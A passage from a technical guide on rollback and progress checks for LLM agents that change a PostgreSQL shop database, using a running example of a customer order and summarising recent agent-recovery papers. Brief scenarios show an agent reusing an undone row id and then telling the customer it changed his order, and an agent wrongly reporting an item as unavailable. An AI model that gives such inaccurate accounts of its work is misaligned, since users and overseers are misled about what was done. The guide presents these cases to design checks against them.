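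UPDATE stock SET quantity = quantity - 3 WHERE item = 'B';  -- UPDATE 1
COMMIT;                                                     -- COMMIT
```

All three commands succeed but leave the order wrong. Order line 9001 still lists 3 units of A, while the shop has taken 3 units of B out of stock. No constraint connects an order line to a stock level, so PostgreSQL accepts the result, and the shop may not notice until somebody packs the order.

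The agent's mistake was choosing A, which first affected the database in step 2, when the agent inserted line 9001. The agent should therefore return to the savepoint before step 2. In general, an agent should return to the savepoint just before the first step that carried out a decision it has now dropped.

The error message can't identify that step, because the right savepoint depends on the new plan. The same failed update could lead to any of these:

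| New plan | Return to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Try A again, because a delivery has just arrived | step_3 | Line 9001 is still correct |
| Supply 3 units of B | step_2 | Line 9001 names the wrong item |
| Supply 2 units of A and 1 of B | step_2 | Line 9001 has the wrong quantity |
| Put the order under another customer's name | step_1 | Order 501 is wrong too |

The agent can sometimes repair a mistake with less work than returning to a savepoint would take. If it knows that the wrong step changed only line 9001, it can change the item on that line to B with an ordinary UPDATE and keep any later steps.

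### Where to set the savepoints

The agent can return only to savepoints that are still open, so its options when replanning depend on where the harness set savepoints and which ones it has released. Suppose a task has three subgoals of four calls each, and the agent discovers after call 11 that call 7 was wrong. In the last row, the harness considered only call 9 risky.

| Savepoints | Latest one before call 7 | Calls discarded |
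|---|---|---|
| Before every call | Before call 7 | 5 |
| Before every subgoal | Before call 5 | 7 |
| Before risky calls only | None, so a full rollback | 11 |

With one savepoint per call, the agent can replan from any earlier call, provided the harness doesn't release savepoints after successful calls. If it does, it can still undo a failed call, but it can't go back past a successful one. Keeping every savepoint gives the agent a long list of choices, many of them useless. For example, returning to the point between adding an order line and updating its stock is useful only if the plan for that item was still right.

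**One savepoint per subgoal** gives the agent fewer and more meaningful choices. A subgoal is a part of the task that makes sense on its own, such as "supply 3 units of one item". In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested web-browsing agents in which the model first listed subgoals and then carried out each one through several actions. Another model call checked whether the subgoal had succeeded. After repeated failure, the agent either continued planning from the last successful subgoal or wrote a new plan.

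In PostgreSQL, the savepoints for the calls can sit inside the savepoint for the subgoal:

```sql
SAVEPOINT goal_2;                 -- supply 3 units of one item
SAVEPOINT step_2;
INSERT INTO order_lines (order_id, item, quantity)
  VALUES (501, 'A', 3);           -- line 9001
RELEASE SAVEPOINT step_2;         -- the line now belongs to goal_2
SAVEPOINT step_3;
UPDATE stock SET quantity = quantity - 3
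  WHERE item = 'A';               -- error 23514
ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT step_3;     -- automatic; the transaction works again
RELEASE SAVEPOINT step_3;
ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT goal_2;     -- the agent's choice; line 9001 is gone
```

The wrapper still undoes a failed call on its own, and `goal_2` stays open for the next attempt. However, the agent can no longer keep the first half of a subgoal and redo the second. If it also released `goal_2` once the item was settled, and Lee later changed his mind about the item, the agent would have to return to `goal_1` and lose order 501 as well.

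This arrangement depends on where the subgoals begin, and models tend to divide plans too finely. In tests by Aghzal and colleagues, a small model, GPT-5 nano, wrote plans in ordinary language that split 29.5 percent of the steps in human plans into several smaller ones. The model's plans averaged 5.51 subgoals and 11.94 actions, versus 3.04 and 7.08 for the human plans. If a model treated "add the order line" and "take the stock" as separate subgoals, returning to the start of the latest one would leave line 9001 in place. A subgoal should therefore begin where the agent chooses between alternatives. The tests used websites and had no rollback, so they are evidence about how models divide tasks but not about savepoints.

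**Setting savepoints only before risky steps** is a poor fit for PostgreSQL, because one failed query would make the agent lose all its work since the latest savepoint. *Planarian* doesn't require a snapshot after every call, which is reasonable for files because a failed shell command usually leaves earlier files unchanged.

A temporary savepoint around each call fixes that problem, but the agent often makes its decisions at steps other than those where errors are likely. In Lee's order, the riskiest step is the stock update, and rolling back to a savepoint set there would not remove line 9001, which was added earlier.

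For a task as short as Lee's, keeping a savepoint for every call is simplest. For longer tasks, subgoal savepoints with temporary ones around the calls are a better default, though nobody appears to have compared these arrangements on database work. In either case the harness should store a short description with each savepoint. *Planarian* does this for its snapshots and adds the outcomes of earlier attempts from the same point. It keeps these notes outside the saved state, so they survive a rollback. For Lee's order, the list might read:

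```text
goal_1   create the order       database: no order yet
goal_2   supply 3 units         database: order 501, no lines
                                tried: A, failed because stock was 2
```

### How Rollback-Induced Reflection decides

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, published in September 2026, divides recovery into three decisions: when to review the work, which saved state to return to, and what to remember. Its method, Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), saves the environment and the agent's conversation before every action. The same language model fills all the roles, using separate prompts.

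A review starts when the agent asks for a rollback or when a set number of steps has passed since the last review. The agent can only make the request, and a reviewer reads the history and decides whether to continue or go back. If the reviewer declines a request, the agent receives the reason and carries on.

The reviewer also rates how urgent the next review is, with a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The next review then comes after

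$$L = L_{\min} + (1-\rho)(L_{\max}-L_{\min})$$

steps. With the default limits of 4 and 8, an urgent case gets another review after 4 steps and a healthy one after 8.

If an action keeps having no effect, the reviewer is instructed to consider first whether a precondition is missing, which the agent can often fix without going back. The reviewer is also told that a rollback won't help if the agent merely believes something false, because it changes the environment and not the belief. For example, an agent that has misread a column name in a database needs the correct name rather than an earlier savepoint.

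**Where to return.** One model call narrows the history to a range of steps that probably contains the cause. Another compares short summaries of the saved states in that range and picks one. The rule it should follow is

$$r^{*}=\max\{\,i\in[l,u]\cap\mathcal{I}_t \mid \mathrm{Escape}(\sigma(C_i),f_t)=1\,\}.$$

Here $C_i$ is the state saved before action $i$, and $\sigma(C_i)$ is its summary. The range runs from $l$ to $u$, and $\mathcal{I}_t$ is the set of saved states that the system can still restore. $f_t$ is the diagnosis of the failure, and Escape equals 1 if returning to $C_i$ removes the cause of the failure. The rule picks the latest state in which the cause is absent, which keeps as much good work as possible.

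If the diagnosis for Lee's order is "the order asks for 3 units of A, and the shop has 2", Escape is 0 for the state before step 3, because that state already contains line 9001. Escape is 1 for the states before steps 1 and 2. The later of these, the state before step 2, is the right one to return to.

A poor diagnosis can make the rule choose the wrong savepoint, however. If the diagnosis were "the stock update asked for too many units", the state before step 3 would pass the test, because the update hadn't run yet. The rule would then choose step 3 and leave the wrong line in the order. Escape is also a language model's estimate from the summaries, not a value calculated by a program.

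One of the paper's failed runs has the same structure as the mistake with line 9001. In a simulated household, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel, which filled its only hand, and every later attempt to pick up anything returned "Nothing happens." The first two rollbacks went to a point after it had picked up the towel. In the second, the model explicitly counted holding the towel as progress worth keeping.

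RIR restores the conversation to the chosen point but keeps a separate memory of the task's objective, facts about the environment, results from earlier attempts, and an analysis of the latest failure. It adds new facts and results to this memory but replaces the analysis after each failure. The memory omits the agent's current situation because the restored conversation already contains it.

#### What the tests found

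The main test of these parts used ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of simple science experiments, with 271 tasks and the model DeepSeek-V3.

| Version | Success rate | Rollbacks per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RIR | 76.75% | 0.92 | 42.4 |
| Reflection without rollback | 70.48% | none | 36.5 |
| Rollback without reflection | 69.37% | 1.30 | 46.7 |

An ordinary agent with neither part scored 67.89 percent, so each part alone added little, and most of the gain came from combining them. The full version needed nearly ten extra model calls per task for reviews, choices and notes.

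In a test with a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, a poorly chosen rollback was worse than none. Full RIR succeeded on 79.70 percent of the tasks, and reflection without any rollback succeeded on 75.64 percent. Success fell to about 72 percent when the system always returned to the start of the task or chose a restore point in a single model call, even with the same reviews and memory. With the much weaker Qwen3-14B, all the versions with rollback scored within about a percentage point of each other.

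The paper also proves that the best policy that can choose any restore point does at least as well as the best policy that can only restart or go back a fixed number of steps, because its choices include those options. The proof doesn't show that an actual model will choose well.

The evidence on when to review is mixed. With DeepSeek-V3, RIR scored 69.00 percent when it reviewed both at fixed intervals and at the agent's request, although it made more reviews and rollbacks than the adaptive version. With fixed-interval reviews alone, it scored 74.54 percent. With Qwen3-14B, the fixed and adaptive versions scored almost the same.

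RIR had the highest success rate in eight of the nine main comparisons. The exception was with Qwen3.8-27B on GAIA, a set of questions that an agent answers by searching the web, reading files and running code. There, Reflexion reached 52.63 percent and RIR 50.66 percent. Reflexion is an older method that restarts a failed task from the beginning with a written reflection on the first attempt.

The paper attributes this result partly to GAIA's 24-step limit, which leaves few steps in which to benefit from a rollback. But according to a note on its efficiency results, the limit applied separately to each of Reflexion's two attempts, so Reflexion could take up to twice as many steps. GAIA tasks also mostly involve finding information, which often leaves nothing to undo.

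None of the RIR benchmarks is a database task. In ScienceWorld and the household simulation, the system restored a state by resetting the simulation and repeating the earlier actions, and no other users were changing the data. Better evidence may take a while. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers. It notes that AppWorld and τ-bench, two test environments in which agents change stored data, check whether an action was correct but not whether the agent could trace and undo a wrong one.

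### Who picks the restore point in other systems

Three other systems divide the roles differently from RIR. They give the choice of where to return to the working agent, an assistant model or a set of fixed rules.

| System | Who picks the restore point | What the next attempt keeps | Limit on rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIR | Separate model calls, after a reviewer approves | Facts, earlier results and the latest failure analysis | 20 per task |
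| AgentRewind | The working agent | All the notes it wrote when rewinding | None, but five identical failures in a row end the run |
| GA-Rollback | An assistant model, up to a maximum distance | The assistant's feedback and past mistakes | 6 per task |
| DART | Fixed rules | Completed subtasks, but no written lesson | Restarts the task if no restore point qualifies |

In *AgentRewind*, published in August 2026, the working agent itself asks for a list of up to 80 earlier points, picks one to return to and writes a note for its next attempt. On 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, it succeeded 87.8 percent of the time, compared with 62.2 percent for an agent that could not go back.

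One task from these tests, run with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, shows why the choice of return point matters. The agent had to repair an image library and then build a catalogue without altering six deliberately damaged test files. With a wrong setting, the catalogue program overwrote them. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the files each time but lost its repairs, and failed in all 26 restarts. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the catalogue step, kept the repairs and finished the task.

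After each submission in these tests, an automatic checker gave the agent a description of the first requirement its work didn't meet. A database agent may not have such a checker.

*Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes GA-Rollback, in which an assistant model checks each new action and its result, identifies the earliest error and sends the agent back to just before it. The system ignores feedback when the assistant's average confidence in it is too low. In household tasks, it also waits for six actions before the first review. Without that delay, success with a 14-billion-parameter model fell from 88.1 to 80.6 percent, because early reviews interrupted normal exploration.

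GA-Rollback limits how far back one rollback can go, so it may not reach the step that caused the problem. If the limit is four steps and the assistant finds after step 10 that step 3 was wrong, the system undoes steps 7 to 10 and keeps the error. Li and colleagues report that choosing the right step remained difficult in longer tasks. In the RIR comparison on ScienceWorld, GA-Rollback made about three rollbacks per task, and with two of the three models it did worse than an agent with no recovery method. That comparison comes from a competing paper, but it fits the evidence that badly placed rollbacks do harm.

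In *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a program chooses the restore point by fixed rules. Developers divide the task into subtasks in advance and define where each one begins and where its partial results are safe to keep. When a subtask visibly fails, DART returns to the latest point saved for that subtask that passes its checks. If later completed work has used the subtask's output, or if an effect can't be undone, DART restarts the whole task instead.

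In the example, an assistant proposes meeting times and then sends invitations. If the proposed times were based on old calendar data, the system can technically redo only the first subtask. But the invitations have already gone out, and they may be for a time that isn't on the corrected list.

Yang and colleagues examined 47 recovery attempts. DART allowed 35, none of them unsafe, and blocked 12. In one group of scheduling failures, it repeated one action, while a full restart repeated 29. The developers had written and reviewed the subtask boundaries, and the tests covered only failures that produced a visible signal. DART would handle Lee's order correctly if its developers had made the order line and the stock update one subtask, but if they had made them separate subtasks, it would look for a restore point only within the stock update.

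The conflict that DART guards against can arise only with effects outside the PostgreSQL transaction, because a partial rollback also removes any later work inside it that used the discarded rows. Suppose the agent asks a courier's service to collect the goods on line 9001 and then calls `undo_to(2)`. The rollback removes the line but doesn't cancel the courier. The harness should therefore record each outside effect next to the savepoints that precede it, and block any rollback past that effect until the agent or a person has dealt with it.

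For an ordinary database agent, the model can propose a savepoint and give its reason, and the harness can check by rule that the savepoint is open, that no outside effect blocks the return, and that the agent hasn't already gone back there too often. A separate reviewer is worth the extra calls mainly in long tasks, where the agent may not notice that it is stuck. No published test directly compares an agent's own choice of restore point with a reviewer's, so this advice is based on the extra calls a reviewer needs and on PostgreSQL's rules.

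### When the agent still refers to line 9001

Suppose the agent has returned to step 2, added line 9002 for 3 units of B and taken them out of stock. Lee then decides that 2 units are enough. The number 9001 is still in the conversation, and the agent uses it:

```sql
UPDATE order_lines SET quantity = 2 WHERE line_id = 9001;
-- UPDATE 0
UPDATE stock SET quantity = quantity + 1 WHERE item = 'B';
-- UPDATE 1
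```

Neither statement raises an error. Line 9002 still lists 3 units, but B's stock is now 8, as if Lee had bought only 2. A DELETE with the old number would also fail without raising an error. The commit would succeed, and the agent would tell Lee that it had changed his order.

In the AgentRewind tests, leftovers from an abandoned attempt lowered the success rate. The rate was 87.8 percent when the system restored both the files and the conversation and kept notes. It fell to 65.9 percent when the system restored the files but left the abandoned attempt in the conversation. When the system restored the conversation but not the files, the rate was 43.9 percent, below the 62.2 percent of an agent that never went back. Restoring both without keeping notes gave 51.2 percent. These tasks were file-based, so the numbers won't carry over to databases, but a harness still needs to restore the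 conversation and the database to the same point.

After `undo_to(2)`, the harness should sort the conversation like this:

| In the conversation | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Order 501 exists | Keep | Call 1 still stands |
| Line 9001 exists | Remove | The rollback undid it |
| "Add a line for A, then take 3 from stock" | Remove | The agent has dropped this plan |
| A's stock was 2 | Keep, with the time of reading | Other customers can change it |
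| Stock can't go below zero | Keep | The constraint still applies |
| 3 units of A failed | Keep, with the reason | It stops the agent from repeating the step |

The simplest way to do this is to cut the conversation back to the point before call 2 and add a short note. If the harness can't shorten the conversation, the note must also list the numbers that are no longer valid:

```text
RETURNED TO BEFORE CALL 2
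In the database   order 501 for Lee, with no lines
No longer valid   line_id 9001
Lesson            3 units of A failed because A's stock was 2.
                  Read the stock again before using A.
```

The harness has to keep this note, like any log entry, outside the transaction.

RIR's instructions require every recorded cause of failure to include the conditions under which the action failed, because otherwise the agent will treat "X does not work" as a ban on X in its next attempt. The instructions also forbid general conclusions, such as that an object doesn't exist anywhere.

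Even so, the run with the hand towel went wrong in this way. The agent couldn't pick up the cloth because its hand was full, but the memory recorded the cloth as something it couldn't interact with. Only the fourth rollback went back far enough to empty the agent's hand. The agent then picked up the towel again, and the memory still led it to avoid the cloth it needed. Recording "A is unavailable" for Lee's order would be the same kind of error, since the shop could still supply 2 units.

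A model can overlook a note, so the wrapper can add its own check. It already records the values that each call returns, so it can move them to a list of invalid identifiers when it undoes the call. *Always-On Agents* makes a similar point about tracing mistakes: a system can't roll back an action's consequences unless it recorded the necessary information when it acted.

If a later statement uses a number from that list and changes no rows, the wrapper should report a failure:

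```text
CALL 6 CHANGED NO ROWS
line_id 9001 belonged to call 2, which you undid.
Current line for order 501: line_id 9002.
```

The wrapper shouldn't reject every statement that contains 9001, because the same number could be a price or a valid key in another table. It should also remove a number from the list if a new row receives it, which can happen when the numbers come from a table instead of a sequence.

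An agent could also avoid the problem by reading the order's current lines before it changes one. This requires an extra query, and the agent has to remember to run it.

### How to stop repeated rollbacks

An agent that can always roll back may never finish its task. In the run with the hand towel, six of nine rollbacks returned to the same point. In another RIR failure, the agent had to make red paper. It read a recipe for mixing paper and red paint, but then tried 39 ways of referring to the paper and never tried to mix anything. It rolled back 14 times, seven of them to the same step, before reaching the 150-step limit.

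The systems in the table all stop eventually, but a high overall limit allows a lot of waste. RIR permits 20 rollbacks per task, although its agents averaged about one per task in ScienceWorld. It also rejects a rollback request if the agent has taken no action since the last rollback, because going back again would change nothing.

RIR shows the selecting model how many times it has already returned to each point and tells it to prefer lower counts. In the hand-towel run, the model described a count of 1 as lower than a count of 0. A program can compare two numbers reliably, so the harness should enforce limits on repeated returns itself.

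For a database agent, these rules would be a reasonable start:

- **Allow two returns to the same point.** After that, the harness offers only earlier savepoints. It has to identify the point by the calls that still stand, not by the savepoint's name, because the wrapper gives the next attempt a new name. After `undo_to(2)`, the next call gets the savepoint `step_4`, but it starts from the same state as `step_2` did.
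- **Require a different next step.** When the agent asks to go back, it must state what it will do instead. If its first change after the rollback matches one that failed from the same point, the harness refuses it unless the agent has read new data that could alter the result. A delivery of item A, for example, would justify trying A again.
- **Set a limit for the whole task.** GA-Rollback's limit of six came from tests that balanced success against cost on other kinds of work, so it is only a starting value. The count must continue through every partial rollback and restart.

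Requiring the agent to name a different step addresses the red-paper failure better than a limit does. The restore points in that failure were mostly sensible, and going back further wouldn't have helped. The agent needed a new idea, which the recipe already contained.

When the agent reaches the limit, the harness should roll back the whole transaction instead of committing what is left, and give a person the list of attempts with their original errors. In Lee's case, committing could leave an order with no lines, which is useless to Lee even though it satisfies every constraint in the database.

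## Checking partial progress before the next step

The mismatched version of Lee's order, which had a line for A but took stock from B, raised no error because it broke no declared rule. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes similar failures in reporting, such as a query that runs without errors but groups the data by the wrong key or omits a filter the user asked for.

A progress check is a query or constraint that tests the work before the commit. A mistake is easiest to undo if the check runs after a step succeeds and before the harness releases that step's savepoint, because a single partial rollback then removes only that step. Later, undoing the step either discards correct work as well or requires compensation.

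The wrapper needs a few more lines to run checks:

```text
# in run_call, after the model's SQL has succeeded
send SAVEPOINT before_checks
run the checks that are due, and record what they find
send ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT before_checks
send RELEASE SAVEPOINT before_checks
if a check found a fault in this call:
    send ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT mark
    send RELEASE SAVEPOINT mark
    return "this call undone", what the check found
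```

The temporary savepoint protects the step from its own check. If the check contains a misspelt column name, the error aborts only the check, and the harness can report a faulty check instead of undoing good work. Rolling back to this savepoint also removes anything the check changed.

### Row counts

After an UPDATE, INSERT or DELETE, PostgreSQL returns the number of rows affected. The model can state the number it expects as part of the tool call, and the wrapper can compare the two:

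```sql
UPDATE stock SET quantity = quantity - 3 WHERE item = 'b';
-- UPDATE 0   (expected 1: the item is called 'B')
```

The same comparison catches an UPDATE without a WHERE clause, which might change every order in the shop. It also catches effects of concurrency that are hard to foresee. In an example from PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation*, a table has two rows with the values 9 and 10. One transaction adds 1 to both while another deletes the rows equal to 10. The DELETE skips the 9, waits for the other row, and then skips that one too because it is now 11. It removes nothing, although the table contained a 10 both before and after the update.

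Row counts don't catch the mismatched order. The agent expected to insert one line and update one stock row, and it did.

### Comparing order lines with stock

To find the mismatch, the harness has to know how much stock there was at the start. It records this between BEGIN and the first savepoint, so that no partial rollback removes the record:

```sql
SELECT item FROM stock ORDER BY item FOR UPDATE;
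CREATE TEMP TABLE opening_stock ON COMMIT DROP AS
  SELECT item, quantity FROM stock;
```

The check then lists every item for which the quantity on the order differs from the quantity taken out of stock:

```sql
SELECT item, COALESCE(ordered, 0) AS ordered, COALESCE(taken, 0) AS taken
FROM (SELECT item, sum(quantity) AS ordered
      FROM order_lines WHERE order_id = 501
      GROUP BY item) AS l
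FULL JOIN
     (SELECT item, o.quantity - s.quantity AS taken
      FROM opening_stock o JOIN stock s USING (item)) AS c
USING (item)
WHERE COALESCE(ordered, 0) <> COALESCE(taken, 0);
```

For a correct order the query returns no rows. For the order with a line for A and stock taken from B, it returns two:

| item | ordered | taken |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 |

The agent can see from this that the line and the stock update refer to different items. It still has to choose which savepoint to return to.

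Without the FOR UPDATE lock, another customer's purchase would look like stock taken for Lee. But the lock makes other customers wait until the task ends, which is too long for a busy shop. A trigger on the stock table removes the need for the lock by recording each change with the ID of the transaction that made it. The check then adds up only the changes from its own transaction.

### Forcing deferred constraints early

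PostgreSQL can postpone checking some constraints until the commit. According to PostgreSQL's *SET CONSTRAINTS* documentation, these are unique, primary-key, foreign-key and exclusion constraints declared deferrable, as well as constraint triggers, which run a function to test a rule. PostgreSQL always checks CHECK and NOT NULL constraints immediately.

If PostgreSQL detects a constraint violation only at COMMIT, the agent loses the whole transaction because it can no longer roll back to a savepoint. `SET CONSTRAINTS ... IMMEDIATE` makes PostgreSQL run the deferred constraint checks at once, while the agent can still roll back to one.

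The shop could use a constraint trigger to forbid orders without lines:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION require_line() RETURNS trigger LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  IF EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM orders WHERE order_id = NEW.order_id)
     AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM order_lines
                     WHERE order_id = NEW.order_id) THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'order % has no lines', NEW.order_id
      USING ERRCODE = 'check_violation';
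  END IF;
  RETURN NULL;
END $$;

CREATE CONSTRAINT TRIGGER order_has_line
  AFTER INSERT ON orders
  DEFERRABLE INITIALLY DEFERRED
  FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION require_line();
```

Suppose the agent has undone line 9001 and wrongly believes that the order is finished. The harness runs the test before it commits:

```sql
SAVEPOINT before_checks;
SET CONSTRAINTS order_has_line IMMEDIATE;
-- ERROR 23514: order 501 has no lines
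ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT before_checks;
```

Order 501 is still there, and the agent can add a line. The error here is the result of the check, so the harness should treat error codes beginning with 23 as a failed check and other codes as a fault in the check itself.

Rolling back to `before_checks` matters even when the test succeeds, because it restores the trigger's deferred mode and the pending test. Without the rollback, the trigger would stay in immediate mode, and PostgreSQL wouldn't test order 501 again at the commit, even if the agent had deleted the line in the meantime.

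### Conditions for every step and conditions for the end

Some conditions must hold after every step, but others are false at some point in any correct plan. The table follows a correct sequence of steps for B, in which the agent creates the order, adds the line and then updates the stock.

| Condition | After creating the order | After adding the line | After updating the stock | When to check |
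|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stock is negative | true | true | true | Every step |
| Every line belongs to an order | true | true | true | Every step |
| The order has a line | false | true | true | End of the subgoal |
| Lines match the stock taken | true | false | true | End of the subgoal |
| The order is for 3 units | false | true | true | End of the task |

If the harness runs the stock comparison after every call, it rejects this correct plan:

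```text
CALL 2   add a line for 3 units of B       INSERT 0 1
CHECK    B: ordered 3, taken 0             call 2 undone
CALL 3   take 3 units of B out of stock    UPDATE 1
CHECK    B: ordered 0, taken 3             call 3 undone
```

The agent tried the two statements in both orders, and the check rejected both attempts. It may well conclude that B is unavailable and tell Lee so, even though 10 units are on the shelf. Declared constraints can cause the same problem. If two products swap shelf numbers and the numbers must be unique, the first UPDATE creates a duplicate, so the swap needs a constraint that PostgreSQL can defer.

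*ToolGate* (2026) gives a formal rule for a single tool call. A call $t$ that returns the result $r_t$ and changes the state from $S$ to $S'$ is valid if

$$P_t(S)\;\land\;Q_t(S,r_t)\;\land\;\bigl(\mathrm{Inv}(S)\Rightarrow\mathrm{Inv}(S')\bigr).$$

$P_t$ is what must be true before the call, and $Q_t$ is what its result must satisfy, such as a row count of 1. Inv is an invariant, a condition every call must preserve. "Lines match the stock taken" can be an invariant only if a single tool, such as `add_order_line`, adds the line and updates the stock in one call.

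### What a check can see

The harness has to run its checks on the task's own connection, because only that connection can see the task's uncommitted changes.

Whether a check sees what other sessions have committed since the task began depends on the isolation level. At read committed, two checks in a row can return different results because another session may commit between them. At repeatable read and serializable, repeated checks return consistent results, but those results may be out of date.

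Suppose the shop limits each customer to 5 units a day, and two agents each order 3 units for Lee at the same moment. Each agent's check counts only its own 3 units, so both checks pass and Lee gets 6. PostgreSQL's repeatable read isolation level doesn't prevent this, but its serializable level does, by cancelling one of the transactions.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case on PostgreSQL 18.1 in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. An agent was allowed to delete a stored item only if no other record referred to it. When another transaction had inserted a reference but not yet committed it, a check inside the deleting statement missed the reference in all 100 trials. Requiring both transactions to lock the item's row first eliminated the error and raised the median time only from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds. In the wrapper, such a lock must come before `before_checks`, because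 rolling back to that savepoint releases any lock taken after it.

Zheng and colleagues also measured how often a check blocks harmless changes. They compared three ways of deciding whether an agent's planned write was still safe after someone else had changed the data. A rule that blocked the write after any change to the database blocked all the harmless cases. A rule that compared the row's version number blocked 80 percent. Testing the condition that mattered blocked none, but it let through all five dangers that its condition didn't cover, such as an approval that had since expired.

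The wording of the result can also affect whether an agent repeats an unsafe action. Four small open models retried the unsafe action 48.2 percent of the time when they were told only that a version had changed and were given possibly outdated data. The rate fell to 1.6 percent when the message included the failed condition and the current value. A reply such as "B: ordered 0, taken 3" is therefore much better than "check failed".

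### Who should write the checks

People know rules that aren't in the database, but they mostly write checks for failures they have already seen. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of incidents in one production agent system. Thousands of tests and hundreds of checks prevented none of the new silent failures, but they stopped 87 percent from recurring. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of real agent software, found that developers' code only partly covered 39 percent of the expected constraints and omitted another 15 percent.

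A check that tests too little can pass an incomplete step. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, give the example of an invoice row that exists but lacks its amount. Checking only that the row exists would miss this, so they also tested the invoice number and the amount. In a simulated customer-activation task with injected faults, hand-written checks after unclear replies raised success from about 58 to 80 percent. Allowing a retry after a failed check gave about 72 percent, since each retry could meet a new fault. The simulated services sometimes did only half a job, or finished it but lost their reply. A PostgreSQL statement inside an open transaction doesn't do this, so the gain may be smaller there.

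The model doing the work can easily write a check for each task, but it tends to write checks that are too weak. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) asked models to write conditions that the results of 420 Python and Java functions should satisfy. They counted a set of conditions as correct if the working function passed it, and as complete if the set also rejected every deliberately broken version.

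| Model | Correct | Correct and complete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% |

Both models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better. In a sample of 50 incorrect sets, 34 percent of the failures came from conditions that nobody had required. Such conditions would reject correct work.

False rejections add up in a long task. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) estimates a check's false-alarm rate as $1/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of correct examples on which the check has held. With 48 examples, the estimate is 2 percent. Even at that rate, a correct task with 50 independent checks would pass all of them only 36 percent of the time.

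A model that misreads the task will probably repeat the mistake in its checks. If it takes Lee's order to be for 2 units, it will test for 2. Writing the check from Lee's request before writing the SQL helps somewhat, because the model then can't just restate what its SQL does. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 satisfied the model's own conditions even when those conditions were too weak, and only separate tests exposed the problem. A builder can similarly test a SQL check on a copy of the database by setting a savepoint, creating the mismatched order, confirming that the check fails, and rolling back.

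Models do better at describing fixed tools in advance. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had a model use documentation and records of earlier calls to infer what each of 100 synthetic tools requires and changes. Agents that chose tools using these descriptions succeeded on 98 percent of tasks, compared with 99 percent with the reference descriptions. A person could review such a description once, and the harness could turn it into a check for every later call.

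A separate model is less likely to repeat the first model's misreading, but it makes its own mistakes when judging. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test on mathematics problems in which a model accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones. It is safer to have the second model write a query and let the database evaluate it.

For Lee's order, the developers should write the permanent rules, such as requiring order lines to match stock. The model, or a second model, can add conditions specific to the task, such as the 3 units. A model then needs to judge only what no query can check, such as whether a note to the customer is polite.

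### Results from Agentic Transaction and SagaLLM

*Agentic Transaction* validates each unit of work before later steps can use it. It looks at execution errors and a language model's review of the work, and it also measures how far the agent's code rests on what the agent found in the data. For this, a small separate model with 0.6 billion parameters calculates a confidence score for the decisive parts of the code:

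$$c=\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Bigr)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the small model gives to the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, the short pieces of text a model works with. The system calculates $c$ with and without the agent's notes on the data. If the notes barely change $c$, the code probably ignores them, so the system retries the step, at most twice.

On 104 data-analysis tasks, the system scored 74.6 percent, compared with 64.0 percent for Claude Code using the same underlying model. With a stronger model, the gap was smaller (77.4 versus 74.2 percent). The system also needed more than twice as many coding steps. In one subject area, its score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 percent when failed attempts stayed in the workspace and the agent's memory. This result supports undoing a bad step before continuing. No test removed the validation alone, so it is unknown how much of the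 gain came from it. The tasks involved analysing files, not changing a shared database.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gives the checking to separate agents with contexts of under 1,000 tokens, because a model in a long conversation can lose track of earlier constraints. In one test, Claude 3.7 had to revise a family's dinner plan around a delayed flight. Its new plan left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive and moved the dinner past its deadline, although the prompt stated all three constraints. The checking agents keep such constraints outside the conversation and test each new plan against them.

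The evidence for SagaLLM is a set of case studies from March 2025 on four planning problems, without success rates. They show the kind of error that a separate check should catch, but not how often such a check catches it. For a database agent, the harness can store the constraints as SQL queries, so no model has to remember them.

### How benchmarks score partial progress

Several recent benchmarks give agents credit for unfinished work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, averages 27.25 checkpoints per task. Pass-or-fail scoring would give the same score to an agent that did nothing and one that missed only the last step. The benchmark tests the checkpoints against the final state, so the agent can reach them in any order.

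*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) also scores the state after the run, and it can credit earlier checkpoints automatically if the final product is right. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) comes closer to step-by-step checking because a model infers the database's state after every tool call, but a judge compares only the last state with the expected one. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) includes intermediate states in its evaluation and reports the share of subgoals that a model judge considers met.

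Such scores are a poor guide to whether an agent should continue. The mismatched order could have four checkpoints: the order exists, it has a line for 3 units, 3 units have left the stock, and the line and the stock agree. The agent passes three and scores 75 percent. An agent that stopped after creating an empty order would score 50 percent if the fourth checkpoint counts as met when there is nothing to compare, and 25 percent otherwise. Yet the empty order is easier to fix and will not lead anyone to pack the wrong goods.

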